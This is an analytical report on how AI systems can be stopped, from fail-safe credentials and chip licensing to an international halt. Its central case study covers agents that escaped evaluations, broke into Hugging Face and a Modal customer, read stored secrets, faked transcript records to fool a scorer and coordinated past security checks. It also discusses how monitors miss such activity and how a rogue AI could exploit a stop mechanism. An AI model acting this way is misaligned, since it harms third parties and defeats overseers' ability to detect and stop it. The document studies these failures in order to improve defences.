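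Some stops cannot be tested in full. HSE gives the example of canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would use up. Deleting every copy of a model's weights is similar, although a company could practise on a model it was about to retire.

### Covering every copy

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the simple case for an off-switch assumes people can trace the danger to components within their reach. That is hard when thousands of copies of a model are running. Adding channels gives people more ways to stop each copy, but they still have to stop every one. If each of 1,000 copies had its own stop that worked 99.9% of the time, and failures were independent, the chance of stopping them all would be about 37%.

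A stop that acts on a whole data centre avoids this multiplication, but it needs a backup that works differently, because its failure would leave every copy running. Either way, people need a complete list of where the model is running, including test environments and rented computers. Like the record of tasks that Lu proposes, this list must be impossible for the agents to edit.

### Off when contact is lost

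Engineers can design a stop to act when it receives a signal or when a signal ceases. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve that loses its hydraulic supply. The loss is dangerous if the valve needs that supply to shut the process down, but safe if the valve shuts the process down whenever the supply fails.

An AI company could apply the second design by giving its agents credentials that expire every few minutes unless a separate machine renews them. A broken cable or crashed server would then stop the agents, whereas with an ordinary switch it might leave them running and unreachable. An agent that blocked its overseers' messages would also block its own renewals, and so would stop unless it could forge them.

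This design also makes the stop more reliable against ordinary faults, because many failures that would otherwise stay hidden cause an immediate shutdown. If four-fifths of the hidden failures in the earlier example did so, λ would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 a year, and the probability of failure on demand with yearly tests would fall from 5% to 1%.

An emergency stop still needs testing, as the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 showed. The oil rig had an automatic "deadman" stop that should have sealed the well when power, communication and hydraulic pressure were lost. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found wiring faults in both of the stop's redundant control units. One fault had drained a battery and disabled the first unit. The second unit probably worked only because another battery failure happened to cancel out its wiring fault. The CSB concluded that the stop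 had most likely fired, but the drill pipe had buckled out of position and kept the well from sealing. Neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required anyone to test the stop.

Expiring credentials would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computer, because the copy would not need them. Stopping it would require a mechanism built into the hardware, such as chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run.

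The main drawback of defaulting to off is false stops. In the example above, each channel would cause 0.08 a year. If either of two channels can stop a group of servers, a company with 500 separately controlled groups would have about 80 false stops a year. For the oil industry, Hauge and colleagues list the consequences of false stops as lost production, emissions from burning off gas, and the dangers of restarting. An AI company would lose unfinished work, and its customers might lose services that people depend on. Outsiders could also shut the agents down deliberately by interfering with the renewal signal.

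If two of three channels had to agree before the system stopped, a single faulty channel could not stop it. If the channels were tested yearly and a tenth of failures were common-cause, the stop would fail on demand about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for two channels that can each act alone. An AI system would still have to disable two channels to defeat the stop. The company could also wait a few minutes after losing a signal before stopping the system, but those minutes count towards its response time, and the agents would be out of contact during them.

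False stops can eventually make the stop less reliable, because staff tired of interruptions may bypass it. Hauge and colleagues list leaving safety devices switched off after maintenance as a typical operating error. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* predicts that several safeguards will weaken together in this way, because the same pressure to get work done leads staff to grant exceptions and remove alarms that never seem to detect anything. A bypass should therefore expire automatically, and the agents should pause if nobody has restored the stop by then.

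If suddenly halting a system would be dangerous, the default has to be a safe state rather than off. For example, a hospital that used agents to schedule operations would need simpler software or trained staff ready to take over, and would have to practise the handover as regularly as the emergency stop.

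## How developers stop their own models

A company that hosts its own models can end a run, revoke an agent's credentials, withdraw a model from customers or halt its training. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic used all four controls in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also published a timeline, accurate to the minute in places, of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July and how its staff stopped them. The incident showed how long staff took to notice that capable agents were misbehaving, decide to stop them and find every copy.

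### Pausing a session, a task or a training run

The mildest control pauses a single session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model got out of its test environment and posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions, since each can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

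OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on the machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access to the model after this test.

The safeguards on OpenAI's Astra model can also stop customers' tasks. When they flag an action, ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may ask the user to review it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. This is a sensible default because there may be nobody available to review the action, though OpenAI warned that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work.

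Halting training is more expensive. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI later said it had held back its largest run until 28 August. The company could therefore stop training for weeks when it chose to, at what it called great cost.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company now monitors its agents. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system finding concerning activity.

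A separate half-hour applies to the most serious alerts. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both half-hours run in full, the pause comes about an hour after the system first detects the problem.

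In June, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, that diagnosis would be a reason to pause, because the alert was real. Staff would also have to pause if they were still unsure after half an hour.

The rule still depends on an automated system ranking the alert as severe. OpenAI also says only that it "expects" a pause, which leaves responders some room not to pause, and it did not say in its August accounts how often they have paused anything. A rule about responding to alerts is also not enough if an agent can get past the monitors, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic.

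OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it covers all tool use. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Staff may also fail to respond when paged. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI said it was working on a system that would page staff and end the evaluation if they did not respond within a short time. It was also building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the eventual aim as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". All of this was still under development in late August.

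### From a missing file to a break-in

The July incident originated in May, when agents in training encountered tasks they could not finish. On 12 May, one agent needed a file it did not have, so it left a note asking other agents for the file on an internal service that supplied them with software. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they were using the service to exchange messages. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

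On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The agents continued until the volume of their activity brought the service down late on 4 July. On 5 July, staff investigating the outage discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running within five and a half hours of opening the incident. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

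The rebuild erased the message board but not what the models had learned in training. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board that afternoon. On 9 July they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing company. On 11 July they began taking confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and over the next two days they gained administrator access to parts of its systems and copied private code. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later.

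By the time OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, agents were attacking the company's own research systems. Staff began ending ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by 20 July. That day they also found evidence connecting their agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI still had to stop the models elsewhere in the company. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible and had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family, which had been in light use.

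### Where the three weeks went

The delays are easiest to compare if the count starts when agents regained internet access on 8 July.

| Stage | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 11½ days |
| Decide and begin the stop | Alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Staff begin ending runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Stop the evaluations | 19 July, 17:37 | All new runs blocked, by the end of 20 July | At most about 30 hours |
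| Find the remaining copies | 20 July | Last known checkpoint shut down, 29 July | About 9 days |

Deciding and beginning to act took about 1% of the three weeks. Detection took more than half, and most of the rest went to finding the remaining copies.

In June, unlike in July, most of the delay came after detection. Monitoring raised an alert within about 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access, but eight days then passed before anyone took the service offline. Fixing the problems in both incidents would have required better detection as well as quicker decisions.

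OpenAI took so long to detect the July intrusion partly because of what it had chosen to monitor. It had chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but acknowledges that it did not run them on these evaluations, in which agents practised breaking into computers. Those monitors were the most likely to detect agents breaking into real systems. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. Hugging Face, which could not read the agents' reasoning, cut them off about two days after they got in and six days before OpenAI's alert.

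Five and a half hours is a fairly quick response for an organisation, but the agents did a lot in that time. At 14:43 on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. If staff had paused the evaluations within half an hour of the alert, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read those secrets.

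Ending the evaluations did not remove everything the agents had set up. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind. Ending runs without removing such material can make the next incident easier.

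The search for copies shows why verification needs its own procedure. Staff reported all work with the model family as shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI was still stopping related training and inference on 25 July. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the research model, and the next day staff found the extra checkpoint. The announcement may have been accurate about the main model, but the company evidently lacked a complete list of where the family was running. Such a list might have made the nine-day search much shorter.

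Restarting the evaluations on 7 July may have been the most consequential decision. One internal team had known about the message board since late May, and on-call staff had known since 27 June. But the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not know about it or understand its importance. Their team fixed the weaknesses it had found and let the tests resume, although the models had learned to look for others. OpenAI now says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A useful rule would require someone to explain why the behaviour occurred, as well as how the agents got in.

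### Whether the agents opposed being stopped

The best evidence on the agents' motives comes from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

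The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents soon worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version made no such check. Most agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment hoped to learn how the scorer worked. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

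This resembles Palisade's maths experiment, where models avoided shutdown because their work was unfinished. But nobody appears to have told the July agents to stop. OpenAI says it ended their runs directly, so the incident does not show whether they would have obeyed.

The agents' behaviour when they lost access gives some indirect evidence. After Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, one agent decided that its connection had failed because the service was overloaded, and waited for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. Both seem to have treated the cut-off as a technical fault, although most of the other agents had already stopped running by then.

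A large group of agents, including several of the attack's main coordinators, stopped all at once at about 01:30 on 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but think some outside process probably ended their runs. If so, an ordinary interruption disabled much of the attack, even though the agents were skilled at breaking into computers.

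Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs. In one, an agent accepted "permadeath", its peers' word for permanently losing its test target, because the result might help the others. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to keep running, but it would not reassure anyone trying to stop the whole group. Stopping an agent also achieves less if another can pick up its work. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger computing budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others.

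The agents tried to conceal things. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of commands, all of them small tests, in 96 transcripts (about 7% of the total). The reasoning they saw behind these fakes was about fooling the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past security checks that blocked their next step, but very rarely about hiding from people. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

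The stops were slow mainly because people did not notice, did not pass on what they knew, and could not quickly find every copy. There is little sign that the agents tried to keep themselves running. But whatever the agents intended, the faked records matter for future stops because investigators need reliable records to find out what is still running. A technique for deceiving a scorer might also deceive the people verifying a shutdown.

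### What the outside investigators could check

The investigation covers almost none of the period in which OpenAI was stopping its agents. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June through 13 July, and the alert that led to the stop came six days after that period ended. There is therefore no independent account of how the agents behaved on 19 July, when staff began ending their runs, or of the search for the remaining copies. Wijk and colleagues also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent a recurrence.

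Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They pressed for more, and they estimate that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the message board's activity. This is a good reason to let investigators ask for more data, since a single visit would have given them a much poorer picture.

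Wijk and colleagues could not read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is therefore less certain than their counts of agents and messages.

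OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment.

Investigations like this need staff who are willing to help, as well as data. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation and that Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's response. The Associated Press (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed all three in October for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three researchers dispute that account and fear that former colleagues will now be more reluctant to work with outside organisations. OpenAI says the dismissals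 were not about safety concerns.

### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly that their actions were unauthorised, and the monitors would have had many chances to catch them. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. If its misses were independent, even a monitor with a 5% chance of catching each agent would have had a 93% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁵³). In practice the misses would be correlated, because the agents were running on similar models and doing similar things.

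But an alert "more than a day" earlier may still have come too late to protect the customer whose application on Modal the agents broke into. OpenAI does not say exactly when its monitors would have raised the alarm. The agents first took information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so an alert just over a day before that would have come about 52 hours after they reached the internet and about 20 hours after they broke into the application.

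OpenAI also had the benefit of hindsight. While reviewing old transcripts, it improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the system behind the claim includes those improvements, OpenAI had already tuned it for some of the cases in the test. OpenAI also does not report the test's false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged half of all agents would easily have caught the attack, but staff would soon have stopped taking its alerts seriously. A fairer test would mix incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen with a large amount of ordinary work.

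Staff would still have had to act on the page. The June alert came two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, but the evaluation continued. The 30-minute rule is therefore as important to OpenAI's claim as the monitor. If staff had followed the rule, a day's warning would have given them ample time to pause the evaluations, though perhaps not to find everything the agents had already set up elsewhere.

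The monitoring may also work less well on newer models. Korbak and colleagues mention that people are less able to monitor the chain of thought of "Astra-class models". The July agents' reasoning was easy to read, and Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents did not seem to be trying to disguise it. OpenAI's claim is probably right about a repeat of the same incident with the same models, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that reasons less openly or learns to be careful about what it writes.

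### What OpenAI told Congress

In August, two members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI for information about the incident. OpenAI replied that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It did not hand over the logs the representatives had requested. By then, members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

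Casar (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August and calls it insufficient. Casar's response of 2 September lists questions that remained open, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and whether the company had identified every unauthorised action. Another concerned reports, which OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied, that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI could answer that question without publishing raw logs, which it has good reason to withhold because they may contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. The answer matters because an automatic shutdown cannot respond to activity that nothing is monitoring.

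Software that ended the evaluations at the moment of the alert on 19 July would have saved at most five hours and 34 minutes. It would not have shortened the eleven and a half days before the alert, or found the remaining copies without information about where they were. Automation would be more valuable if the new monitoring reduced detection to minutes, because most of the response time would then be the time people take to decide.

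## Stopping a system from outside the company that runs it

OpenAI's own staff ended the July evaluations. If a developer could not stop its system, or refused to, other people would have to cut off something the system needs, such as rented computers, electricity or chips.

| Who acts | What they withhold | What else stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider | The customer's accounts | The customer's other work | Copies on other companies' machines |
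| A data-centre operator | Electricity | Everything else in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| A chip-licensing authority | Permission for chips to run | All other work on those chips | Copies on chips that need no licence |
| Several governments together | Any of these, above a certain size | Much of the AI industry | Small or hidden systems |

People could close accounts or cut power today. A licensing authority for AI chips and a joint halt by governments are still proposals.

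### Closing the account or cutting the power

A cloud provider can end everything running under a customer's account without the cooperation of the customer or the model. This works best against a developer that rents all its computers from one company. Google and Meta own large data centres, so much of their work has no outside provider that could shut it down. Anthropic rents from several providers, so an outside authority would have to get all of them to act.

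If a model had escaped its developer, a provider would first have to find which customer was running it. Export controls are giving some providers a reason to identify their customers. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia also reportedly demands customer lists from "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, before allocating chips to them. These records could help investigators trace a large rogue deployment, but they would be much less useful for finding one copy of a trillion-weight model, which needs about eight chips, or 1% of the licensing threshold.

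Cutting power to a data center doesn't require knowing which customer is running the system. But a grid operator can cut only the mains supply, after which the building's batteries and generators take over, often for a day or more. A quick stop therefore needs somebody inside the building, or at least the cooperation of the data center's operator. The weights also stay on the disks, so anyone who restores the power could restart the system.

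### Chips that need a licence to run

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a more selective control in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that checks whether the chip has permission to run. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity, which the module can prove.
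2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence for that chip, valid for a limited period, and signs it with a secret digital key.
3. The module checks that the signature is genuine and the licence is in date. It also checks that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, is valid and up to date.
4. If every check succeeds, the chip runs normally. Otherwise the module blocks it. A milder version could slow the chip instead.
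5. To stop the chip, the authority declines to renew the licence.

The owner could load the licence from a file, so the chip would not need an internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls this "offline licensing" and describes it as a measure governments and developers might adopt later if the risks justified it.

A chip stops when its licence expires, so the length of the licence determines how long a stop takes. If licences last 30 days and expire evenly through the month, half the chips stop within 15 days of the authority's decision and the last one after 30. In the earlier illustration, where the time a system needs to get out of reach starts at 60 days and halves every four months, a 30-day stop is fast enough for only four months. One-day licences would be fast enough for about two years, not counting the time needed to detect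 the problem and decide. But with one-day licences, a fault at the licensing authority that lasted more than a day would stop every licensed chip in the world.

CNAS found that much of the necessary technology is already widely used. Apple's chips prevent unauthorised applications from being installed on iPhones, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some companies already sell hardware that needs an operating licence. But these commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

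CNAS therefore suggests strengthening the chips in stages. An early version could be a firmware update. Engineers could then make chips *tamper-evident*, so that interference leaves permanent marks for inspectors to find, and later *tamper-proof*, which would make inspections less important. They could also put thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking the licence separately, so that an attacker could not remove the check by defeating one block.

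The protections a shutdown mechanism needs depend on who is resisting. CNAS was mainly concerned with owners who had obtained chips illegally. A developer that refused to stop its model would pose the same problem, since it would have the chips and engineers who could tamper with them. A model that had broken into an unsuspecting company's servers would probably have no physical access to the chips, and the company would want to help shut it down. In that case, firmware flaws and theft of the signing key would be bigger worries than physical tampering.

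### Replacing the chips already installed

CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. That estimate doesn't include the time to replace the chips already in use with licensed ones.

If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip required a licence once the design was ready, older chips would provide half of the total after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If work began now, their share would fall to an eighth between mid-2031 and the end of 2033. Cotra forecasts covert and persistent rogue deployments inside an AI company for February 2027.

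Delay also increases the amount of unlicensed computing power. At the same growth rate, companies would have nearly three times as much after 18 months of development as today, and 16 times as much after four years. If a model needs only eight AI chips, an eighth of the world's supply would still be far more than enough. Chip licences could therefore limit how large a rogue deployment grows long before they could prevent a small one.

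Firmware updates could bring some installed chips into the scheme sooner. CNAS suggests them as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely. An owner could avoid the scheme by not installing the update, unless the chip already blocked outdated firmware.

### What Congress is considering

No chip bill close to passing in the United States would create a stop of this kind. The Chip Security Act comes nearest. It would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense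 bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote on it within days.

Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who used to design computer chips, planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, keeps the tracking but not the startup block. The draft that CSIS examined in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* even prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and postponed any decision on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study.

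Tracking is still useful for shutdown, because authorities can't cut power to chips they don't know about. But the version that a House committee passed in March covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not produce a list of those in American data centres, where US companies do much of their training. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) also points out that the department could choose periodic inspections over electronic tracking. Unless inspectors came at short notice, an owner could move the chips before the inspection.

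The industry disputes whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

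Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025 it presented its new monitoring software for data centres as optional. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets them prove where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. The software reports a chip's location but doesn't give anyone a way to stop the chip.

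### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy, so the remaining point of control is the hardware needed to run them. A 2024 paper by researchers from the University of Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere called computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", as HotHardware reported in *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. A file of weights on the internet has none of those properties, whereas advanced chips are bulky and expensive, and few companies design them.

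This control weakens as developers get the same ability from smaller models. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory today, and the memory needed for that ability halves every year.

| Years from now | Memory needed | Hardware that could hold the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 GB | Eight H200 chips |
| 1 | 500 GB | Four H200 chips |
| 2 | 250 GB | Two H200 chips |
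| 3 | 125 GB | One H200 chip |
| 5 | 31 GB | One high-end gaming card |

Within five years the model would fit on hardware that hobbyists own. If the hardware requirement halved every six months, this would take two and a half years, less than CNAS's longer estimate for developing secure chips. The licensing scheme is mainly for data-centre chips. Extending it to gaming cards would apply it to millions of ordinary owners, whose existing cards would have no security module.

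The table describes new models that match an old one's ability. A stolen file does not shrink in the same way, though compressing each weight from eight bits to four would halve its size, with some loss of quality. Someone who stole today's best model would still need a server to run it years from now. A dangerous model that runs on a gaming card is more likely to come from a developer who trains a smaller model and publishes it.

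Even then, hardware would limit what the model could do. An operation that needed 10,000 copies would require roughly 10,000 gaming cards, and whoever ran it would have to buy them or break into machines that had them. Defenders would also have several more years of AI progress to draw on. That might be enough against a model that finds security flaws, because better defensive AI might keep pace with it, but a model that could help design a biological weapon might be dangerous even as a single copy.

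### An international halt

MIRI wants governments to halt development before anyone can publish or steal such a model. In November 2025 its researchers proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence while leaving existing AI applications available. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders usually estimate it took to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it.

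Enforcing such limits would take much more than a way to switch off data centres. Governments would have to:

- track chips from the factory to the data centre, and find the ones already sold
- check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, since the same hardware can serve customers or train a new model
- look for undeclared facilities, using intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers
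- restrict some research, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models within the same limit
- keep existing weights secure

The restriction on research would be especially hard to verify because a few researchers can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without the heavy electricity use that lets outsiders notice a large data centre.

The agreement would also restrict existing models less than new ones. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Someone with stolen weights could therefore run a copy on a cluster too small to fall under the rule on declared facilities. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

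Concentration in the chip industry makes the proposal more feasible. CNAS noted in 2024 that the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips was in a few allied countries, so few governments would have to agree to require the necessary features in every new chip. This advantage will shrink if China learns to make comparable chips on its own. MIRI's agreement would include China from the start, which would solve that problem but be much harder politically.

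ControlAI made a more modest case for a government-run shutdown mechanism, arguing that a regulator with evidence of an emergency might need to stop several companies at once but had no infrastructure for doing so. A regulator could build that infrastructure for one country without waiting for a treaty. The regulator would need current contacts at every large data centre, a way to prove that an order was genuine, and regular drills. The infrastructure could not stop anything abroad, but it would shorten the response time within the country.

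### Last resorts

If copies of a hostile AI had already spread around the world, governments would have only very destructive options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation paper, examines three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. They are meant for an extreme case in which the AI threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its machines. METR found nothing close to that in its 2026 studies.

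| Measure | How well it might work | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Highly uncertain | Widespread damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Might slow the AI's spread, but would not remove it | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
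| Releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue AI | Speculative, though more promising than the others | People might lose control of these programs too |

Disabling computers with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would take many weapons. Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to about a tenth of its strength. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people would need it to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

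The internet has no central switch, since its designers built it to route around failures. The United States might have most influence over the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could store the addresses it needed. Physically disconnecting the main exchanges and undersea cables would be more effective, although Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection could not be done quickly enough to be useful. Meanwhile, people would have to search for the remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

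The specialised programs could either multiply to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, or find and delete its copies. A deleting program might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computers. But to win, the deleting program might need so much independence that people could no longer control it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should concentrate on preventing that spread and planning a joint response in advance. The paper doesn't estimate what any of the measures would cost, and it leaves out local ones such as cutting power to particular data centres, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better where authorities know what to target. This conclusion therefore applies after containment has failed, and an AI that still depended on a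 few known buildings would be far easier to stop.

### A switch that others could seize

The most serious objection to a built-in remote stop is that someone could misuse it. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia argues that such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do great damage. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence weakened trust in the systems around it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

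The scheme could enable coercion as well as hacking. A government that could withhold licences could threaten another country's hospitals and banks, or close down projects it disliked. Foreign buyers already worry about this. Nvidia published its argument shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, as MLex reported in *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring such customers, but their suspicion is also a problem for the scheme, because if they switch to chips from countries that require no licence, the stop will cover less of the world's computing power.

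A rogue AI could exploit the switch too. With a stolen signing key, it could issue licences for its own chips and keep running. It could also block renewals for everyone else and threaten to keep blocking them unless people left it alone. The switch might then give it more power than it would have had without the switch.

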